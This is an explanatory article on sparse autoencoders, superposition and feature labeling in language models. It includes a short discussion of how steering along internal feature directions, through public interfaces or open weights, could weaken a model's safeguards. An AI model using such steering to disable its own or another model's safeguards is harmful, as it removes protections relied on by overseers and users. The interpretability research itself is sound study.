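# Sparse autoencoders, interpretable features, and the dual-use problem of exposing a model's internal directions

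## How language models store concepts as directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active features, many of which match concepts that people can name, such as a bridge, French text or flattery. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computation inside it. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal space, and anyone who can push the model's activity along that direction can change what the model writes. Developers can use this to strengthen a safeguard, but other people can use it to weaken one. How serious this dual-use problem is depends partly on how models store concepts and partly on who has access to which models' internal activity.

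### From prompt to output

A language model predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The model replaces each token of the prompt with a list of 2,880 numbers and passes these lists through 36 layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect a "river" three words earlier. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

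An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. It is a vector, an arrow in a space of 2,880 dimensions. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 such vectors, or about 104 million numbers, none of which is labeled.

Layers add to the activation; they do not replace it. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated as a channel through which all the layers communicate. Leaving out a rescaling step, the total after layer L is

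h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

where h_0 is the token's starting list, a_k is what the attention block of layer k added, and m_k is what the feed-forward block added. The stream itself computes nothing. Whatever a layer writes into it stays there for every later layer, unless one of them cancels it. So a person who adds a vector of their own halfway up is doing the same kind of thing that a layer does. That is why steering, changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a direction while it runs, is possible at all.

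### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron, a single unit in a feed-forward block that outputs one number, can respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small language model with one layer and 512 neurons, and describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A neuron with several unrelated triggers is called polysemantic. An observer learns very little from seeing this neuron fire, and changing its output disturbs how the model handles all four kinds of text.

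The residual stream is worse in this respect, because nothing gives any single coordinate a meaning of its own. One could rotate all the coordinates and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would behave identically.

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the model has more concepts than neurons to store them in. Bricken and colleagues use a toy case to show that they can also arise for another reason. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and four equally common concepts, A to D, never occur together and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69.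 Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two concepts, even though the example has no overlapping directions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the main alternative. A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. The dot product is a single number that measures how far an activation points along that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

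The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, and that concepts present at the same time add. For concepts with directions d_1, d_2, … and strengths z_1, z_2, …,

activation = z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + …

The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. The classic evidence for concepts as directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", but this evidence is uneven. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

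Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models store all their concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they store some this way. The strong version is almost certainly false, because GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because it can be true even if one concept or model doesn't fit.

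Whether researchers find linear structure also depends on which concept they test for. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect one concept chosen in advance. Probes for "black stone or white stone" were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against linear storage. Probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The model did have linear structure, but for a concept nobody had first thought to test.

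Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, divide the hypothesis differently, into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum like the one above. Linear accessibility means that a dot product recovers each strength from the activation, to within a small error. The first can hold without the second, and the distinction matters in practice because linear representation justifies adding a direction to shift the model's behaviour, while linear accessibility justifies reading a concept's strength from the activation.

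### The superposition hypothesis

The superposition hypothesis holds that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. The linear hypothesis could be true without superposition, since 2,000 concepts could have exactly perpendicular directions in a space of 2,880 dimensions. Superposition in its usual form does require the linear hypothesis, at least for the concepts in question, because it describes how the directions for those concepts are arranged.

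Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Only two directions can stand at right angles on a flat sheet, but three can share it if they point to the corners of a triangle:

- bridge = (1, 0)
- French text = (−0.5, 0.87)
- flattery = (−0.5, −0.87)

Any two of these vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so each concept, when present, lowers the readings for the others. Networks commonly contain a step that sets negative numbers to zero, which can remove this interference if only one concept is present at a time.

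| Active, each at strength 1 | Activation | Readings for bridge, French, flattery | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Bridge and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the recovery is perfect. When two are active, both readings are half their true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, so a flattering French text about bridges looks the same as a text with none of the three concepts. The scheme works well only if concepts are rarely active together. If each concept appears independently on one token in a hundred, two or more coincide on about 3 tokens in 10,000. If each appears independently on half of all tokens, two or more coincide half the time.

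Trained networks do find such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues gave a tiny network five concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were almost always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. In a pentagon, each concept also produces a positive signal for its neighbours, so setting negative values to zero no longer removes all the interference. But they note that a network can also learn to subtract a small constant first, which removes weak noise.

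High dimensions are far roomier than a sheet of paper. Two random directions in 2,880 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in size, against 0.5 in the triangle, and the number of directions that can nearly avoid one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues work out the price. Suppose at most k of m concepts are active at once, and the total leak into any reading must stay below some tolerance ε. Then it is enough that every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the worst overlap is roughly √(log m / d), and setting that equal to ε/k gives

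d ≈ k² · log m / ε²

up to a constant. They also prove that no cleverer arrangement does much better so long as the reading is linear. A larger stock of concepts is therefore cheap, since m enters only through its logarithm. Simultaneous use is expensive: doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions required.

All this shows that superposition is possible and that small networks use it under the right conditions. It is not yet known whether superposition explains what happens inside large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes it as a hypothesis, partly because methods built on it can find readable features even where there is no superposition. A rival account, also from 2026, explains polysemantic neurons without superposition.

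### Direction, concept and feature

Much of the literature uses "feature" for several different things, and arguments about dual use go wrong when they slide from one to another.

A concept is an idea that people can name. Whether a sentence is about bridges, for example, doesn't depend on any language model. (Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include units of information that a model relies on but that people have no words for.) A direction is a geometric object in the model's activation space. That space contains infinitely many directions, and most of them mean nothing to anyone. Adding the direction for "cat" to the direction for "car", for instance, gives another direction that corresponds to no sensible idea.

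In a sparse autoencoder, a feature is one unit, with its own direction and its own strength on each token. Training produces the feature, and a person or another model then looks at the texts on which it is active and gives it a label, such as "bridges". The label is a guess that the feature tracks the concept, and it needs separate evidence. Lee and colleagues observe that two research groups can both report on "gender" and mean different things. One group had studied word pairs like "king" and "queen", while the other had studied gender bias in sentences about nurses.

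A concept can have more than one direction. Garg and colleagues show that the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction along which the model writes it. Suppose a model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). These overlap, so a dot product with (1, 0) would count some of "happy" as "cat". The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy", so it separates the two even though it points in a different direction from "cat". Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that changes a behaviour when added may be only one of several places where the model stores the relevant concept.

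### Three levels of access

What anyone can do with a direction depends on their access to the model. Three levels cover most cases.

| Access | What a person can read | What a person can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The output, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | The prompt |
| Steering interface | Also which features are active, and how strongly | Also the strength of the features on offer, while the model runs |
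| Full weights | Every parameter and every activation | Everything, including permanently by further training |

Auditors call the first of these black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. Full weights correspond to white-box access. Steering interfaces are harder to classify. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies viewing some internal activity as intermediate, "grey-box" access, but full access to view and change a model's internal states as white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "de facto white-box" access for the most permissive interfaces, where users can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. The system in *NNsight and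 NDIF* (2024) comes close, since it runs researchers' experiments on remotely hosted models.

Public steering interfaces are usually narrower. On the website Neuronpedia, a visitor can pick a feature of a small open model, set its strength, and see how the output changes, up to 240 times an hour. Goodfire offered a similar interface for a much larger model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and used it to make the model talk like a pirate. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports that the company removed about 3.5% of the features, some because they were harmful and others because they never activated. In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had retired the interface.

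An operator can do all of this because the model stays on the operator's machines. Developers lose that control when they release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and alter. OpenAI acknowledges that after such a release it can neither add protections nor revoke access. Llama's weights are also public, so Goodfire's filter and the later shutdown denied a determined user little more than a convenience.

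Someone who has a model's weights still has to train a sparse autoencoder, or find a published one, to learn which direction stands for which concept. A person limited to prompts cannot add a direction to the model, even if somebody has published its exact values. They might still use knowledge of a feature to choose their words, since Bricken and colleagues list designing inputs that activate a given feature among the uses of a good decomposition.

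### Two senses of dual-use

Something is dual-use if it can help both people who protect a system and people who want to misuse it. In interpretability, the term covers two separate worries.

One risk is misuse, where somebody learns which directions matter to a model's safeguards and uses that knowledge to get harmful help from the model. The other is acceleration, where a better understanding of how models work lets developers build stronger ones sooner, even if nobody involved has bad intentions. OpenAI's risk framework makes a similar distinction, with separate categories for biological and chemical capability, cyber capability, and AI self-improvement. Acceleration is also a selling point, and Goodfire now markets a product to model developers by promising targeted interventions to improve performance.

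Misuse and acceleration need different remedies. The risk of misuse depends on what a particular model can do and who can alter its activations, so limiting access can reduce it. Acceleration depends on methods that carry over from one model to the next. The developers best able to use those methods already have the full weights of their own models, so restricting what outsiders can do with a steering interface does not slow them down.

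## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild most of any given activation. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. People work out what each direction responds to after training.

### Collecting activations

First, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save its activations at one chosen point. The model's own parameters stay fixed. Bricken and colleagues saved 8 billion activations from the feed-forward block of their one-layer model. In a deeper model, researchers have to choose a layer, and the autoencoder describes only the layer it was trained on. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, because they expected to find abstract concepts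 there. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, chose a layer five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. They wanted one late enough to contain many features, but not so late that it was useful only for predicting the next token.

Researchers usually rescale the activations before training. Templeton and colleagues multiplied them all by one number so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. The scale matters because training balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty, and a penalty that suits short vectors would be much too weak for long ones.

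### The encoder and the decoder

The encoder turns an activation x into one strength per feature. Feature i has its own encoder vector e_i and its own bias b_i, which is a single number:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A feature with a bias of −1 therefore stays off unless the dot product exceeds 1.

The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

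x̂ = b_dec + f_1(x)·w_1 + f_2(x)·w_2 + … + f_F(x)·w_F

Here w_i is the decoder vector of feature i, F is the number of features, and b_dec is a constant vector that the decoder adds. The linear representation hypothesis describes the same kind of sum, but here training has to find the vectors, and the result x̂ only approximates x. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

The number of features, F, is normally much larger than the number of dimensions in the activations. A sparse autoencoder has only two layers, but one with about a million features for activations of 2,880 numbers would need roughly 6 billion parameters.

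With so many vectors available, there are endless ways to write any activation as a sum, and most of them are useless. Bricken and colleagues point out that recovering the strengths means working out a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is impossible unless nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero.

### The training objective

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible. Templeton and colleagues used this one, given here in simplified notation:

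loss = average over x of [ |x − x̂|² + λ · ( f_1(x)·|w_1| + … + f_F(x)·|w_F| ) ]

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so a larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty adds up the strengths of the features, which makes it an L1 penalty. An L0 penalty would count the active features, but a count changes only in jumps, so ordinary training methods would have no slope to follow.

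The penalty multiplies each feature's strength by |w_i|, the length of its decoder vector, so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty just by lengthening the vector and lowering the strength. For example, a feature with decoder vector (1, 0) and strength 2 contributes (2, 0) to the reconstruction. Lengthening the vector to (10, 0) and cutting the strength to 0.2 gives the same contribution. If the penalty ignored length, it would fall to a tenth of its former value, although the code would be no sparser. With length included, the product of strength and length is 2 in both cases. Templeton and colleagues therefore treat this product as the feature's strength, and the decoder vector scaled to length one as its direction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes an older remedy, which is to hold every decoder vector at length one during training.

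A low loss is only a proxy for what researchers want. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an unlimited dictionary with a separate direction for every possible activation. It would rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

### A worked example in two dimensions

An autoencoder built from the triangle of directions used earlier to illustrate superposition is small enough to work out by hand. Its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for bridges, (−0.5, 0.866) for French text and (−0.5, −0.866) for flattery. The encoder uses the same three vectors with zero bias, and λ is 0.1. Each vector has length one, so the penalty is a tenth of the total strength.

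| Input | Dot products | Strengths after ReLU | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.433) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The first input is the bridge direction at strength 2. Its dot products with the other two directions are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero, and the bridge feature alone reconstructs the input exactly.

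The second input combines the bridge and French text directions, each at strength 1. The encoder should return 1 and 1, but it returns 0.5 and 0.5 because the two directions interfere, as in the earlier table. The reconstruction points in the right direction but is half as long as it should be.

The problem is in the encoder, not the dictionary. Strengths of 1 and 1 would rebuild the second input exactly, for a loss of 0.2, but this encoder cannot produce them. Changing the encoder vector for bridges to (1, 0.577) would remove the interference from French, since its dot product with the French direction is zero. But its dot product with bridge plus flattery is also zero, so the encoder would miss the bridge in that input. Every encoder vector that gives 1 for bridges has some interference, because the three directions add up to zero and its dot products with the other two must therefore total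 −1.

The limitation remains in real activations, even though they have thousands of dimensions and far more room. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that an encoder shared by all inputs can give worse codes than a separate search for each input. Bricken and colleagues knew of such search methods but chose the weaker sparse autoencoder because a sufficiently powerful search might recover information that the language model itself cannot extract. A sparse autoencoder has about the same power as one of the model's own feed-forward blocks.

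The example also shows two ways the penalty distorts the result. Even the perfect reconstruction in the first row has a loss of 0.2. Reducing the strength from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 of squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.005, so training pushes the strength below its correct value, an error called shrinkage.

The other distortion is in which features the autoencoder learns. If the dictionary has a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.866), for "bridges described in French", one feature at strength 1 can rebuild the second input with a loss of 0.1. Using separate bridge and French features at full strength would give a loss of 0.2. Training favours the composite feature if the combination is common and the dictionary has room for it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a "red triangle" feature that replaces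 "red" and "triangle". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that if two concepts always occur together in the training text, no amount of training on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka

Several variants of the method keep the encoder and decoder but change how features turn on or what training rewards.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models, removes the penalty on strength. The encoder computes all its readings, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The loss is only the squared error, so training no longer favors lower strengths. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the choice of active features and searching for the strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's strengths in ReLU autoencoders, as shrinkage would predict, but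 not in TopK autoencoders.

The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated it is. In the triangle with k = 1, the mixed input would keep either the bridge or the French text, but not both. The choice of k can matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and only 23.4% at k = 50. BatchTopK keeps the largest readings across a batch of tokens, so each token has k features only on average and a complicated token can have more.

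JumpReLU addresses a different weakness of the ReLU. Interference often produces a small positive reading for a concept that isn't there. Suppose the false reading is 0.2 and a true one is 2. A bias of −0.2 removes the false reading but also reduces the true one to 1.8. JumpReLU instead gives each feature a threshold, say 0.3. Readings below it become zero and readings above it stay unchanged, so the two readings become 0 and 2.

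Rajamanoharan and colleagues combined JumpReLU's threshold with a penalty on the number of active features. This count gives training no slope to follow, because a tiny change in the threshold nearly always changes nothing for a single token. Averaged over many tokens, the change does have an effect, which they estimated from the readings close to the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK for the same number of active features. People and automated scorers found the two methods' features about equally easy to interpret.

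Neither variant removes the interference in the triangle. With the same encoder vectors, TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 both return 0.5 and 0.5 for the mixed input.

Matryoshka autoencoders address the problem of which features an autoencoder learns. Suppose a comma activates two perpendicular directions, one for punctuation in general and one for what is special about commas, each at strength 1. Two separate features would have a total strength of 2. Sparsity favors a single feature along the diagonal, which needs a strength of only 1.41 and counts as one active feature instead of two. As dictionaries grow, general features therefore tend to break up into specific ones. Bricken and colleagues named this feature splitting. Sometimes the general feature remains but stops activating on cases that a specific feature covers, which is called absorption.

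The remedy is to train nested dictionaries together. For example, the first thousand features might have to rebuild every activation on their own, as would the first ten thousand, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at every size. A comma feature late in the list can't help the first thousand features rebuild an activation, so an early punctuation feature still has to respond to commas. Bussmann and colleagues found that this reduced absorption and made it easier to detect or erase a chosen concept, but made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a second training run may still not reproduce the same useful features.

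### How features get their labels

Training numbers the features but does not label them. To label a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the passages where the feature is active, and sort those passages by how strongly it activates. A person or a language model then reads the top passages and writes a short description.

Since the description might be wrong, the next step is to score it. In the automated method that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, GPT-4 wrote a description from samples of text. A language model then had to predict, from the description alone, how strongly the feature would respond to other samples. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. The first five features in one of their dictionaries, which nobody had picked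 for their quality, give an idea of the range:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one would score about 0.

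A feature's strongest examples can make it look more interpretable than it is. Bricken and colleagues therefore divided each feature's range of activation strengths into 11 intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the researchers graded 412 intervals without knowing which came from features and which from neurons, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the grader could not even form a guess. The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could predict a feature's effect on the output. Given a description, a language model predicted whether the feature would make a particular token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

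More recently, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) scored descriptions of features by giving a model a description and a shuffled list of passages, then asking it to pick out the passages that activate the feature. *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent to explain features.

The meaning of a description's score depends on which mistakes lower it. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to "stop" only at the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scored well under an earlier method because it covered every case where the feature was active, and the method gave too little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where the feature was inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

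### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the features from their autoencoders with single coordinates, random directions and the output of two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The autoencoder features had clearly higher description scores in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the scores were comparable to those from independent component analysis, and in the final layer there was hardly any improvement. The researchers suggest that the autoencoders may work less well there, or that features in late layers may be harder to describe from the input text because they mainly affect the output.

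They also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Given the text "Alice and Bob went to the store, and Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The researchers copied feature strengths from a version of the sentence with a different name and measured how far the model's prediction moved toward the new name. They had to change fewer features than principal components to get the same effect.

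Bricken and colleagues published their results a few weeks later. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron behaves similarly. They did the same for a second model, trained from a different random starting point, and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first Arabic feature.

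The features could still have reflected patterns in the text and had little to do with the model. To check, the researchers randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features responded to single words. Others responded to odd subsets of code or mathematical text, and the researchers could not make sense of them. So training had given the model a structure that the text alone did not supply.

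To measure how much the features left out, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. This harmed the model's performance 21% as much as deleting the layer would have, so by this measure the 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The best of the 131,072-feature dictionaries recovered 94.5%.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the method would work on a commercial model by training three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which for the largest autoencoder is less than one feature in 100,000. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, meaning that their squared error was at most 35% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

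Many of the features were abstract. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. The researchers also used this feature to steer the model. Another feature responded to mistakes in computer code. It was active on division by zero, invalid inputs and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence.

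The larger dictionaries also contained a great many dead features, which never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. A dead feature uses up memory and computation and contributes nothing. Gao and colleagues applied the same definition to GPT-4 and had a much lower rate:

| Autoencoder | Features | Dead | Live, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
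| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The large dictionary had eight times as many features as the medium one but only a little over four times as many live ones. The GPT-4 autoencoder had half as many features as the large one for Claude but more live ones, partly because of how it was trained. If a feature's reading is negative on every input, the ReLU always returns zero, and training gets no signal about how to revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead features to match activations that the autoencoder rebuilt badly. Gao and colleagues started each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and added a term to the loss that trained dead features on the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in their tests.

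Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary with 12 million live features. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it came up in the text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent a concept without its own feature through a combination of broader features, so the lack of a "Barnet" feature wouldn't show that the model knows nothing about Barnet.

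The GPT-4 results also cast doubt on the percentages of recovered performance. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstructions into GPT-4, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Yet the same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the measure that compares the damage with that from deleting the activations. Deleting the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a poor substitute scores well by comparison. This problem affects the figures of 79% and 94.5% less, because Bricken and colleagues deleted only a feed-forward block and left the residual stream in place. For large models, the comparison with computing power is more informative, and it suggests that the missing part of each activation matters a lot.

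### Open suites from 2025 and 2026

The early autoencoders covered one layer of one model. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has separate autoencoders for the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block and the residual stream. Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and the residual stream autoencoders at four depths also come in versions with about a million.

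McDougall and colleagues combined several of the earlier fixes. Their autoencoders use JumpReLU thresholds and Matryoshka training. The sparsity penalty grows with the distance from a target number of active features, between 10 and 150 depending on the version. Another penalty applies to features that are active too often, which tend to be harder to interpret. At its strongest setting, this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat versions of the models, they trained the finished autoencoders further on conversations.

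The suite also includes two relatives of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so its features describe the computation the block performs rather than the activations at a single point. A crosscoder is trained on several layers at once, because a concept may be spread across layers in a way that a single-layer dictionary would miss. Both help researchers trace how one feature leads to another.

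*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a similar suite for Chinese open-weight models. It provides features for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. It presents the features as tools for building better models as well as for understanding existing ones, so it is an example of interpretability that could also speed up AI development.

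These suites spare other researchers most of the cost of training, but researchers still have no agreed way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that they have become less interested in new autoencoder designs and more interested in whether the existing ones help with practical tasks, such as working out why a model behaves strangely.

### Reading a feature from its weights

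Labels based on activating texts describe when a feature is active but not directly what it does to the model, which anyone who wants to steer with the feature also needs to know. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to find this out from the weights, without running any text through the model. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors. The encoder vector determines what turns the feature on, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the residual stream.

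A language model has two vectors for each token in its vocabulary, one to represent the token as input and one to score it as a possible output. The dot products of a feature's encoder vector with the input vectors show which tokens tend to activate the feature. The dot products of its decoder vector with the output vectors show which tokens the feature makes more likely. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 9B raises the scores of "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

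Liu and Deng then asked how many features favour such a coherent group of tokens. A feature passed their test if its top ten tokens were similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and about 26% in Gemma 2 9B. Features that failed may still be meaningful. Liu and Deng set each of the three thresholds at the median of a reference layer, so half the features in that layer were bound to fail each part of the test. A feature for sarcasm, for example, could also be meaningful without favouring any particular group of words.

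The features that passed the test had the predicted effect. Liu and Deng switched them off one at a time and compared each with a similar feature that had failed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, switching off the passing feature changed the score of its top token more than switching off the comparison feature did. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the passing features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

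The results for Llama 3.1 8B show why it helps to look at both vectors. In the early layers, many encoder vectors matched a coherent group of input tokens, while almost no decoder vectors matched a group of output tokens. Someone who looked only at the decoder would conclude that these early features had little to do with words. Toward the end of the network the pattern reversed, and in the last layer more than half of the decoder vectors matched a group of output tokens.

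Other features work mainly through attention. For each token, an attention block computes a query, which determines which earlier tokens it draws information from, and a key, which determines how much later tokens draw on it. Liu and Deng found features at every depth whose decoder vectors strongly affect queries or keys in the next layer. Switching off one of these features changed the relevant attention pattern more than switching off a comparable feature did, by a median factor of at least 43 for features that shape queries and at least 9 for features that shape keys. A label based on the texts that activate such a feature may not reveal that suppressing it changes which earlier tokens the model uses.

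## How far a feature's label can be trusted

The label "Golden Gate Bridge feature" makes three separate claims:

- Specificity: the feature is active only on text about the bridge.
- Sensitivity: the feature is active on all text about the bridge.
- Causal role: the model uses the feature when it deals with the bridge.

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 passages are about bridges, and a feature is active on 200 passages, including 90 of those 100. Its sensitivity is 90%, but its specificity is only 45%, because the other 110 passages are about something else. Neither number predicts how the model would behave without the feature. (Statisticians call these two measures recall and precision, and use "specificity" for something else.)

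### Specificity

To measure specificity, researchers take text on which a feature is active and judge whether the concept is there. Templeton and colleagues gave this job to another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, which used the following scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the passage |
| 1 | The label fits the passage vaguely, or fits a part far from the active token |
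| 2 | The label fits the active token loosely, or fits the text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly describes the text that activated the feature |

Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched the feature's label. The researchers had chosen these features because their meanings seemed straightforward. The strongest activations matched the labels well, but the ratings fell as the activations weakened. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure activated weakly on repair instructions about which holes to put parts through.

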